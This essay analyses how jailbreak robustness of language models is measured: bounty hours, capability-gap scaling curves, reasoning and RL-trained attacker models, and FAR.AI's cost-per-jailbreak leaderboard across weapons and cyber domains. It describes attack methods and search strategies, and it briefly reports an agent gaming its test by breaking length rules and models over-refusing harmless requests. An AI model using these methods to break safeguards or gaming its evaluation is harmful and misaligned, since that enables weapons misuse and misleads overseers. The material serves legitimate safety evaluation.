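Thousands of hours of red-teaming without a universal jailbreak are more reassuring than a break after six hours only if an hour of one person's work is worth about as much as an hour of another's. Anthropic's own results contradict that assumption. Nobody in the bounty for the two-stage classifier found a universal jailbreak that gave as much detail as an unprotected model, but expert red-teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the same system with substantial effort and automated tools.

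A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose attacker *i* works for h_i hours and finds breaks at an average rate of r_i per hour. The chance that at least one attacker succeeds is

1 − e^(−(r_1h_1 + r_2h_2 + …)).

Total hours are enough to calculate the chance of finding a break only if all red-teamers find breaks at the same average rate. For example, 300 novices who each average one break per 100,000 hours have a 3% chance of finding at least one if they work 10 hours each, or 3,000 hours in total. A single expert who averages one break every 10 hours has a 63% chance in one 10-hour day.

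Even this model overstates what large groups can achieve, because it treats a person's first hour as equal to their hundredth. Attackers learn how a safeguard behaves as they go, and the five universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's later bounties took an average of about 42 hours each. Active participants in the first trial worked for an average of about 26 hours each, and those in the public demonstration for about 11. Some must have worked much longer than the average, but many probably stopped before the point at which others succeeded, and their hours still count towards the total.

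The demonstration shows how far apart the best and median participants can be. All 339 participants got past the first question, but only six (about 2%) got past the seventh and four past the eighth. Similarly, in the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, only one of the three people who tried every challenge beat the automated search. The median participant's result is useful to a developer worried about ordinary criminals, but few trials report it. The best participant's result matters more if jailbreaks spread, because other people can then reuse in 10 minutes a jailbreak that took one person 30 hours to develop.

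Finding a useful jailbreak also takes more skill than finding any jailbreak, because some make the model less capable. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that two such attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%, respectively. According to Penligent, the Institute's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 appeared to leave the model's performance on public hacking benchmarks intact. A tester who records only the time to the first jailbreak would miss this difference.

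Pay affects who takes part and what they try to do. Anthropic paid $95,000 in the first trial, or about $20 per estimated hour. In the demonstration it paid $55,000, or about $15 per hour, all to the four who finished. Specialists who could earn more elsewhere had little financial reason to join. Participants in the first trial qualified for payment if their jailbreak produced answers with half the detail of the unprotected model's, so they had little reason to improve it beyond that. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that better incentives might have produced more powerful attacks.

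The scoring can also divert attackers from trying to defeat the safeguard. Many of the highest-scoring reports in the first trial earned points with very long answers or with questions that participants reworded until they were nearly harmless. Sharma and colleagues think these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. The attackers found it easier to exploit the scoring than to defeat the classifiers. The trial may therefore have overstated their success and tested the classifiers less thoroughly than one would expect from the hours spent.

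Hours of work are harder to interpret when attackers use tools. The 198,000 attempts on the January 2026 version took an estimated 1,736 hours, which is nearly two attempts a minute. Few people could think of new attacks at that speed, so many attempts were probably automated or small variations on earlier ones. Some participants in the first trial had used other language models to help develop their attacks. An alternative is to estimate the dollar cost of a break, as the research organisation FAR.AI does in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

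Attacks can also be fully automated. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such attack, with access only to the model's outputs, produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers for about $330 in queries. The attack took months to research and develop. The team used accounts that were exempt from bans for its other target, OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5.

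## How does a more capable AI attacker change the result?

Several of the attacks described so far use one language model to attack another. The tester has to choose the attacking model, and a safeguard that stops a weak model may not stop a stronger one.

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured how the attacker's capability affects the result by testing more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models. They explain the results by the capability gap, the difference in general ability between the attacker and the target.

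### More than 600 pairs of models

The attackers were 22 open-weight models with up to 72 billion parameters. Models with safety training often refuse to take part in red teaming, so the researchers first trained the attackers not to refuse. The 29 targets kept their safety training and included closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The researchers measured general ability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in 14 subject areas.

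The researchers used four published attacks that need only the target's outputs. In two of them, PAIR and TAP, the attacking model revises a request after reading the target's replies. Crescendo uses a longer conversation, and PAP tries a range of persuasion strategies without learning from the replies. Each attack had 24 or 25 attempts at each of 50 HarmBench requests, and the researchers kept the result of the best attack for each pair of attacking and target models.

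Attackers' average success rates rose almost linearly with their MMLU-Pro scores. Part of that rise may reflect ordinary competence, because some attackers failed to write a message in the required format, and these cases counted as failed attempts.

More capable targets were harder to break. The highest success rate that any attacker achieved against a target fell slowly as the target's MMLU-Pro score approached 0.62, the score of the strongest attacker, and quickly beyond that. A curve based on these scores accounted for 83% of the variation in this rate between targets, after the researchers excluded four unusually robust models.

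### The scaling curve

Subtracting one exam score from another would treat a rise from 0.50 to 0.55 like a rise from 0.90 to 0.95, although the second halves the share of wrong answers. Panfilov and colleagues therefore convert each score p to a logit, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer:

logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)).

If the attacker scores a and the target scores t, the capability gap is

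δ = logit(a) − logit(t),

and the predicted success rate follows from

logit(ASR) = kδ + b.

The constant b sets the success rate when the two models are equally able, and k sets how quickly success changes as the gap widens. The researchers fitted both constants separately for each target. The median curve, which excludes targets with poor fits, has k = 1.73 and b = −0.79.

The paper uses this curve to forecast a human red-teamer's success rate, assuming that the person would score 0.898 on MMLU-Pro. Against a target that scores 0.80, the gap between the logits of the two scores is 2.18 − 1.39 = 0.79. The logit of the success rate is then 1.73 × 0.79 − 0.79, or about 0.58, which means the attacker would succeed on 64% of requests. Against a target that scores 0.95, the gap is −0.77 and the predicted success rate is 11%. An attacker with the same score as its target would succeed on 31% of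 requests.

These forecasts are less precise than they look, because small differences in score near the top of the scale greatly change the predicted success rate. The rate would be 18% if the second target's true score were 0.93, but 5% if it were 0.97. The scores also may not be fully comparable, because the researchers tested the open-weight models without letting them write out their reasoning but took the closed models' scores from published results.

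The evidence so far supports only a weaker claim than Panfilov and colleagues' conclusion that human red-teamers will lose effectiveness once models surpass human ability. The UK AI Security Institute reports that models already outperform PhD-level experts on its biology and chemistry questions, yet its red-teamers have broken every system they tested, though the best-protected ones took hours. People can also take a trick that worked on one request and reuse it on the next. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their four attacks don't cover everything a human might try.

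### What moves the curve

A better attack method lets a less capable attacker succeed. TAP did best overall and PAP worst, but PAP and Crescendo did better against the more robust targets. The values of k and b for a target therefore depend on the attacks used, and a new attack would change them.

Heavy safety training can make a model more robust than the curve predicts. The four outliers were the three Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B, all early releases from Meta, and they resisted attackers far more capable than themselves. The researchers suggest this is because Llama 2 models are known to refuse too many requests, including some harmless ones, and Llama 3 8B appears to have had adversarial training. Later Llama models returned to the general trend, so the extra robustness came from choices that Meta later dropped.

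The attacker's success rate also depends on the list of requests. In a repeat of the PAIR attack on ClearHarm, a collection of unambiguously harmful requests, every attacker succeeded more often than on HarmBench. Success still rose with the attacker's ability, and the curves relating the two kept their shape but were steeper.

The attacker's judge, the model that grades the target's replies during an attack, mattered less. Earlier researchers often used an expensive model as the judge. Panfilov and colleagues kept two attackers fixed and varied the judge. A more capable judge was better at picking the best of the 25 prompts, which raised the success rate when only the chosen prompt counted. It made almost no difference when a success with any of the 25 counted.

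Some abilities seem to help an attacker more than others. Attackers' average success correlated more strongly with their scores in subjects such as psychology, health and philosophy than with their scores in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues speculate that good attackers rely on psychological insight and persuasion, and they recommend that developers test for these skills as well as for dangerous technical knowledge.

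That is plausible, but the technical scores may be less reliable. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5 3B to comply with harmful requests, its engineering score rose by 17 percentage points and its chemistry score by 16, while its psychology score fell by 3. That training is unlikely to have taught the model so much engineering. An unreliable score correlates less strongly with other measures, including success as an attacker.

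### Are more capable models harder to break?

The UK AI Security Institute found only a weak link between a model's ability and its robustness. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with the average success rate of attacks that people had written for a public contest against AI agents. GPQA scores explained about 10% of the variation in attack success (R² = 0.097). Davies describes the trend as slightly positive.

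The contest's own paper, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), similarly reports that more capable models were somewhat less vulnerable on the whole, but this pattern did not hold when comparing individual models. GPT-4.5 was about ten times as large as GPT-4o and did better on capability benchmarks, but it was not proportionally more robust.

A model's greater ability can even be a weakness when its monitor is less capable. The Institute gives the example of an attacker who converses with the model in a language or encoding that the model understands but the monitor doesn't, so the monitor can't tell that the conversation is harmful.

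Panfilov and colleagues' R² of 0.83 and the Institute's 0.097 are compatible because the two studies compared different sets of models. Panfilov and colleagues' targets ranged from very small open-weight models to OpenAI's o3, and a trend is easier to see over such a wide range. The Institute analyzed leading systems, which are closer together in ability. Panfilov and colleagues also excluded from their calculation the four models whose safety training had made them unusually robust, while the Institute was interested in exactly that kind of difference between developers.

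Ability and protection are also hard to separate in Panfilov and colleagues' data. The targets that scored well above every attacker were closed models, whose developers may have invested more in safeguards. These models also faced fewer attacks because, to save money, the researchers didn't use Crescendo or PAP on them and used TAP only with the strongest attackers. Some of the sharp fall in attack success may therefore be unrelated to the targets' ability. But the curve fitted to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models closely predicted the results for closed reasoning models, which it would not have done if ability were irrelevant.

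The evidence that better attackers succeed more often is stronger, because the researchers tested different attackers against the same targets. Differences in safeguards therefore can't explain the result. The Institute's finding doesn't contradict this, because it compares targets, not attackers. The evidence is weaker for the forecast that human success will fall from 64% to 11%. That forecast keeps the attacker the same and assumes that making the target more capable has the same effect as making the attacker less capable.

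### Reasoning models as attackers

In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) tested attackers that planned their own attacks, rather than following a given method as Panfilov and colleagues' attackers did. They gave four reasoning models a single set of instructions and let each hold ten-turn conversations with nine target models about 70 harmful requests. They counted an attack as successful only if an answer got the highest harm rating, which they reserved for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow.

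As attackers, DeepSeek-R1 broke 90% of the requests on at least one target, Grok 3 Mini 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 71% and Qwen3 235B only 13%. When the researchers put the requests to the targets directly, each target gave answers with the highest rating to at most about 4% of them.

The paper's headline success rate of 97% counts a request as broken if any attacker succeeded against any target, and each request was tried in 36 conversations. The rate is therefore a poor guide to how robust any particular model is. At least one of the four attackers succeeded on 3% of requests against Claude 4 Sonnet, 34% against o4-mini and 90% against DeepSeek-V3.

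Qwen3 235B failed mainly because it often revealed its strategy to the target, and sometimes lost track of its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded more often, but it sometimes refused to continue once it recognised that it had obtained harmful material. These attackers still had their safety training, whereas Panfilov and colleagues had removed it from theirs. An exam score doesn't show whether a model will stay in role or agree to attack, so it is a poor guide to how an unmodified model will behave as an attacker.

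Hagendorff and colleagues argue that using reasoning models as attackers makes jailbreaking cheap and accessible to people without expertise. They also warn of an "alignment regression", in which each new generation of reasoning models could weaken the safeguards of earlier models. Their results support the first claim better, since the attack needed no technical skill. The evidence for the second is weaker because the experiment used four attackers from roughly the same period and did not compare successive generations.

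### Attackers trained for the job

Reinforcement learning can make a model a much better attacker without making it more capable in general. Panfilov and colleagues recognised that this could invalidate their measure, because they use the exam score as a fixed indicator of attacking ability. They noted that attackers trained against one target had often performed poorly against newer ones.

*Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows that training can make a small model a much more successful attacker. A model with only 4 billion parameters was trained to write prompt injections, using only the targets' outputs as feedback. Before training, it never succeeded against the leading models. Two existing training methods also produced attackers that never succeeded against GPT-5.6 Terra, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. After training in stages on a series of targets, the model succeeded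 within ten attempts in 45% of cases.

The researchers then used the trained attacker, without changes, on six models that had played no part in its training:

| Target | Untrained attacker, ASR@10 | Trained attacker, ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0% | 21.8% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 22.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 0.2% | 35.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3.6 27B with the SecOPD defence | 0% | 87.1% |
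| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0% | 95.4% |

SecOPD's designers built it to resist adaptive attacks. A fixed, ready-made attack succeeded 3.6% of the time against SecOPD and never against the other five models, so a static test would have made all six look safe.

The averages include the kind of task the attacker trained on. Against GPT-6 Luna, it succeeded in 80% of cases involving the software platform GitHub, its training domain, but in only 47% of everyday tasks and 15% of shopping tasks. It also broke 30% of AgentDojo cases on GPT-5.6 Terra without training on that benchmark, so it did learn something general. However, these attacks were prompt injections, while Panfilov and colleagues studied jailbreaks. Extracting detailed expert answers through a jailbreak might be harder for a small model.

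Larger trained AI attackers can outperform people. OpenAI reports that its AI attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios recreated from a public contest, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios, but OpenAI had trained it with about as much computing power as some of its largest training runs of this type. Few other attackers could afford that much computing power.

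OpenAI also compared GPT-Red with an ordinary GPT-5.5 instructed to attack. In ten data-theft scenarios against a coding agent, GPT-Red succeeded more often and used fewer tokens. In another test, GPT-Red practised on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, then tried its successful attacks on the real machine. It achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

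*Learning to Inject* (2026) reports that an attacker trained by reinforcement learning did better than ready-made templates and optimisation methods against a range of leading models and defences. A developer who tests only with general-purpose models, however capable, may therefore miss weaknesses that a smaller model trained to attack would find.

### Agents that design attacks

An AI system can also write the program that searches for attacks, as the agents in *Claudini* did for GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B (described earlier). A second experiment shows more about how widely the agents' search methods apply. The agents developed these methods on small, unrelated models, where the task was to make a model output random tokens. The researchers then used the methods for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which was specially trained to resist it.

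The best published method, after automatic tuning, succeeded on 82% of 50 test instructions. The best methods from Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, each succeeded on 100%, and GPT-5.5's best succeeded on 92%. The attacks only had to make the target print a particular word, so these figures don't show that the attacker could make it carry out a complicated theft.

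The agents made most of their progress by combining published ideas and adjusting settings, and produced few new ideas. In one run, Claude started to game the test when it ran out of improvements, for example by making the attack text longer than the rules allowed. That improved its score during development but didn't help on new targets.

The capability gap doesn't cover attackers that use search programs written by an AI agent. Once the agent has written a program, someone without a capable model can run it, though the programs in *Claudini* still need access to the target's gradients.

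### How quickly a robustness figure ages

Suppose a developer measures a safeguard's robustness and then leaves it unchanged while attackers improve. This is the situation that the better-supported half of Panfilov and colleagues' curve describes. For a target that scores 0.80, the median curve gives these success rates:

| Attacker's MMLU-Pro score | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.62 | 9% |
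| 0.70 | 15% |
| 0.80 | 31% |
| 0.85 | 45% |
| 0.90 | 65% |

Better safeguards would lower b and every figure in the table, but the measurement would still become outdated as attackers improved. With b = −3, for example, the predicted success rate would rise from 1% to 17% over the same range of attackers. The rate grows fastest in relative terms when it is low. Doubling the attacker's odds of a correct answer (say, from a score of 0.67 to 0.80) then multiplies the success rate by about 3.3.

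How soon attacks succeed more often depends on when attackers get better models. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models were four to eight months behind closed ones. Attackers can remove an open-weight model's refusals, as Panfilov and colleagues did. If a closed model scored 0.80 at launch and the best open-weight attacker scored 0.70, the predicted success rate would rise from 15% to 31% in about four to eight months, as open-weight models caught up. This is a rough illustration because it applies a curve from older models and assumes that attackers keep using the same methods.

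A new method or a specially trained attacker can make a robustness figure out of date well before a more capable generation of general-purpose models arrives. People broke GPT-5.1 in 13% of scenarios, while GPT-Red broke the same model in 84%. A tester using the earlier training methods would have reported a success rate of zero against GPT-5.6 Terra, but Yin and colleagues reached 45%. Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting existing systems whenever a much stronger open-weight model appears. These results suggest that a new way of training attackers is an equally good reason to retest.

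Developers can reverse the trend by also improving the safeguard. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a type of attack that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, another version of GPT-5.6. Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. However, OpenAI had trained Sol on GPT-Red's attacks, and Yin and colleagues did not test their attacker on it.

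A model update offers less protection if attackers have also improved. Yin and colleagues trained their attacker further against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, which raised its success rate against that model from 35.5% to 82.3%. Meta then released Muse Spark 1.3 and reported better resistance to prompt injection. The original attacker succeeded against the new version in 22% of cases, which is consistent with Meta's claim, but the further-trained attacker succeeded in 74%, although it had never trained on that version.

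## What does it cost to break deployed frontier models, and does it differ by misuse domain?

Most red-teaming results can't be compared across companies because the tests differ. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, ran the same attacks on four companies' models and estimated the dollar cost of finding an attack that works. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports the July 2026 results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. The tests used the companies' ordinary programming interfaces, so the attacks also had to get past any filters around the models.

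The attacks broke Grok and Gemini cheaply in most domains and never broke the other two. None of the four models broke on biology.

### How the leaderboard tests a model

The team collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums, and adapted them to work with any request. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request on their own, and the others modify it or follow it up. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team tested 1,500 combinations, of which a program chose 1,000 at random and one experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. Both sets used the 23 main techniques about equally often, so the expert mainly decided what to add to each.

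The test has 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical questions that have little legitimate use however they are worded, and the other half openly state a harmful aim.

Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the team filtered them in three stages, separately for each model and domain:

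1. The combination must succeed on at least 4 of 8 requests.
2. It must then succeed on at least half of 24 other requests.
3. It counts as a universal jailbreak if it succeeds on at least 75% of all 72.

The early stages should discard few combinations that would have passed the last stage. A combination that works on exactly 75% of requests has a 97% chance of passing the first stage. A combination counts as "universal" if it passes in any one of the five domains, which is a fairly narrow meaning of the word.

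### Random search against an expert's choice

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (2%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

On Gemini, the random program needed about 56 combinations for each universal jailbreak and the expert needed about two. On Grok, the numbers were 16 and 1.3. The expert relied on a small group of techniques that usually help and left out others that made no difference or reduced success. Someone who knew which techniques to use could probably get much of the same advantage without the expert's experience.

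The random and expert attacks tended to succeed most often on the same combinations of model and domain. Timm and colleagues ranked the ten pairings of the two weaker models with the five domains by average success rate. The random and expert rankings had a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean the same order. The researchers conclude that the expert exploited the same weaknesses more effectively rather than finding new ones. If so, a developer can use a cheap random search to learn which domains need work.

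However, some of that agreement comes from the test's design. Both sets drew on the same 67 techniques, and the team used the same requests and judge for both. A method from outside the collection might succeed in different domains.

Grok 4.5 sometimes gave harmful answers without a jailbreak. When the team sent each of the 360 requests ten times without any disguise, Grok gave at least one harmful answer to 15 of them, including 7 of the 36 technical requests about radiological and nuclear weapons. Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol each gave a harmful answer to one request, and Claude Fable 5 gave none.

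### Turning a search into a price

The simplest way to calculate a price is to divide the money spent on a model by the number of universal jailbreaks found. For random search, this gives $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and the average counts ten versions of the same trick as ten finds. Timm and colleagues therefore also calculate a second estimate:

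cost ≈ price per attempt × samples per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-duplicates.

A candidate is one combination of techniques, and a sample is one attempt to use it on one request. The assumed attacker tries candidates in random order and screens each on 8 samples. If at least half succeed, the attacker continues to 103 samples to check that the candidate is reliable. The search stops at the first candidate that passes. The team chose 103 because that many samples can usually distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time.

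Suppose each attempt costs $0.02 and 5% of candidates pass the screen. The average candidate then takes 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75 samples. If the attacker has to try 50 candidates and the correction for near-duplicates is 2, the cost is

$0.02 × 12.75 × 50 × 2 = $25.50.

An attacker who skipped the screen and ran all 103 samples on every candidate would pay $206. An expert might need to try only two candidates, but if 80% of the expert's candidates passed the screen, each candidate would take an average of 84 samples. The expert would pay $6.72, about a quarter of the original price, despite trying 25 times fewer candidates.

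The published estimates vary in the same way. The table shows the cost for an attacker who screens candidates and for one who doesn't.

| Domain | Grok 4.5, with screening | Grok 4.5, without | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screening | Gemini 3.1 Pro, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
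| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

Skipping the screen multiplies the cost of breaking Grok by about five to seven and Gemini by six to eleven, even though neither model's safeguards change. Grok was cheaper to break than Gemini in every setting the team tried, so their ranking is more reliable than the prices.

The ranking of the domains is less reliable. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI says Grok is weakest in cyber, with an average cost of $24 per jailbreak, but in the table cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok broke. This could happen if many of the cyber jailbreaks were near-duplicates or only just passed the 75% threshold, because the second estimate penalises both. Apart from biology, the results don't establish which domain is best protected.

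FAR.AI also wrote that $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain. The technical results contradict this, because no universal jailbreak worked on Grok 4.5 in biology, and most universal jailbreaks from random search worked in only one domain.

The correction for near-duplicates, which is based on how many techniques the successful candidates share, is also questionable. An attacker who picks candidates at random will, on average, find a working one just as quickly whether the working ones are alike or different. Similarity matters more to the developer, who may be able to block ten versions of one trick with a single fix. The correction therefore makes the estimate a better guide to how hard the model is to repair than to what this attacker would pay.

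### What the price leaves out

The price per attempt depends on what the company charges for its model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists Fable 5 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The newest version cost $8 and $40 by November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). If the safeguards and the length of the answers stayed the same, the estimated cost of finding a jailbreak would fall by 20%.

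The cost estimate also covers only an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. An attacker without it would have to collect the techniques, write software to combine them and find a way to grade the answers. Someone who sends hundreds of requests about weapons from one account may also lose the account. Timm and colleagues therefore present the dollar figures as a way to compare models and don't claim that an attacker without the toolkit could break Grok for $102.

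The team also didn't check whether the answers were accurate. The judge looked for specific, relevant and usable detail, so confident but wrong instructions could count as a success.

### What "over $14,200" means

FAR.AI gives this figure wherever it found no universal jailbreak, which includes all five domains for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure comes from a statistical rule for events that never occurred in a sample. If 0.3% of combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would contain no working ones about 5% of the time. A tester who finds none in such a sample can therefore be 95% confident that at most about 0.3% work, and that an attacker would need to try at least 333 combinations on average. FAR.AI converts that number into dollars.

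The bound applies to the average cost, so a lucky attacker could spend much less. If exactly 0.3% of combinations worked, an attacker would have a 26% chance of finding one in the first 100 tried. At that rate, the pool would also contain more than 300,000 working jailbreaks.

The $14,200 bound looks too high for an attacker who screens candidates. It is the same with or without screening, although screening reduced Grok's median cost across the five domains from $925 to $164. If almost every candidate failed the screen, the attacker would use about 8 samples per candidate instead of 103, and the paper's formula would give a bound of about $1,100. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would still be the most expensive to break, but the evidence would no longer support FAR.AI's claim that costs vary by more than a hundredfold.

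More importantly, the bound covers only this pool of static attacks. The team left out methods that learn from the target's responses because running them on so many requests would have been too expensive. It acknowledges that these methods can be particularly effective against the best-protected models. The automated attack on Anthropic's earlier classifiers, which needed about $330 in queries, was one of them. An attacker who used such a method might therefore pay less than $14,200.

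Other tests have found that models can resist single requests much better than multi-turn attacks. Cisco's *proprietary problems* compares the two on 15 models. The attack success rate rose from 2.2% for single requests to 11.2% for multi-turn attacks against Claude Opus 4.5, and from 2.7% to 24.7% against GPT-5.4. However, three Amazon models resisted the multi-turn attacks better than the single requests.

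A model can also give a dangerous answer even if it has no universal jailbreak. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports that the US Government Accountability Office obtained feasible attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in under 12 hours each.

### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside the leaderboard. Version 1.0 requires that known jailbreaks, and those easily found by combining known techniques, do not reliably produce usable help in the five domains. FAR.AI considers this a reasonable minimum because several companies already use defences that stop such attacks, including filters on inputs and outputs and monitors that read the model's reasoning.

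Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fall short of the standard. The team shared the full results with the companies before publication. FAR.AI stresses that meeting the standard doesn't guarantee a model is secure, because the standard covers only static attacks.

The definition also sets no limit on how many harmless requests a model may refuse, so a company could meet the standard by refusing to discuss chemistry at all. Anthropic tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively, accepting that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and warned users of this at launch, although the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

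*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, finds that there is no accepted way to judge whether biological safeguards are effective or to compare them between models.

### Why biology is harder to break

Companies have added extra classifiers for biology, which probably explain much of its advantage. Timm and colleagues measured how often each company's system rejected a request before the model began to answer. The table shows the rejection rates for the technical requests when no jailbreak was used.

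| Subject of the request | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 81% | 97% | 81% | 100% |
| Cyber | 0% | 0% | 81% | 100% |
| Chemical | 39% | 3% | 3% | 100% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 3% | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| Explosives | 0% | 0% | 6% | 100% |

Gemini and Grok rejected most biological requests in advance but few or none in most other domains, so an attacker asking about biology had to get past a filter as well as the model's refusal training. Grok's filter also caught 39% of the technical chemical requests, but even with screening, Grok was cheapest to break in chemistry.

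GPT-5.6 Sol rejected few requests about chemicals or explosives in advance, yet the team found no universal jailbreak for it in those domains either, so its training or later checks must have stopped the attacks.

SpaceXAI's update from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5 shows that a company can improve safeguards in one domain without improving them in others. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

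SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how much a model can rely on its filters. Before the model's release in November, SecureBio tested an early version with its biological classifiers switched off. This version rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, while versions with the full safeguards always refused. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

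When a company has added little protection to a model, the difference between domains can disappear. In FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026), attacks that needed little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time against DeepSeek-V4-Pro in every domain tested, including biology.

The advantage of biology safeguards also depends on what counts as a break. Cisco found that no major chatbot fully resisted questions about biological weapons over five turns (Constantin, 2026, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*). This is consistent with FAR.AI's result, because a model may answer some of these questions even if no single jailbreak works on 75% of them.

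### How the judge affects the count

Errors by the automated judge may partly explain why safeguards appear stronger in biology. FAR.AI's red-teamers checked 600 responses by hand and found that the judge had missed 23.6% of successful attacks overall, with a higher miss rate in biology (33.3%) than in cyber (11.4%). False alarms were much rarer, at 2.3% overall.

These misses matter because a jailbreak has to score 75% to pass. If the judge missed 23.6% of successes for every jailbreak, one that worked 90% of the time would score about 69% and fail. A jailbreak would have to work about 98% of the time to pass. In biology, even one that always worked would score only 67% on average and have less than a one in ten chance of passing.

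The judge's mistakes can't be spread that evenly, since it passed ten biological jailbreaks on Grok 4.3. The miss rate over the whole test may also be different, because the team chose the Grok and Gemini responses so that about half had been counted as successes by the judge. But the true number of universal jailbreaks is probably higher than the published one, and the finding of none in biology is less certain than the same finding elsewhere.

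Judge errors are unlikely to explain the difference between the stronger and weaker models. The red-teamers checked 100 responses from each of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two strongest models on the leaderboard, and after a second review found no successes that the judge had missed.

The judge also does not explain the whole pattern across domains. It was best at recognising successes in cyber, which should have made cyber look easier to break. With screening, cyber was still the second most expensive domain to break, after biology, for both Grok and Gemini.

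### Models released since July

All four companies have since released newer models, and other testers' results suggest that some of the July figures are already out of date. F5 Labs (2026), part of a company that sells security products, scored Grok 4.3 at 16.25 in July on an index where higher scores mean better security. In a later table in its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 scores 93.31 and ranks above Claude Fable 5.1. F5 uses its own attacks, so its scores can't be converted into FAR.AI's prices, but a change this large is a good reason to test Grok again.

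Newer results also raise doubts about whether biology is always better protected than chemistry. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single attempt gets help with a chemical or biological weapon:

| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Biology safeguards were slightly easier to break on all three models. The differences are small, and Gray Swan uses separate sets of requests for the two domains, so one set may be harder than the other. FAR.AI and Gray Swan also measure different things. A filter that stops every reusable jailbreak may still let through an occasional harmful answer.

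Gray Swan also publishes success rates per attempt from its public contests. In the November 2026 contest, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, and about a quarter of them broke at least one model. Attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time (about one in 330) against GPT-6.1 Terra, the most robust model, and 11.4% of the time (about one in nine) against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the least robust. Contestants could adapt their attacks, whereas FAR.AI's test excluded adaptation.

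Companies' own reports are hard to compare with such figures unless they state the attacker's effort. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the company found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

According to the system card, Fable 5.1 has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, so FAR.AI's July result for biology is probably still relevant. The July result for cyber may not be, because Anthropic changed those safeguards to block fewer harmless requests and let all users look for vulnerabilities in source code.

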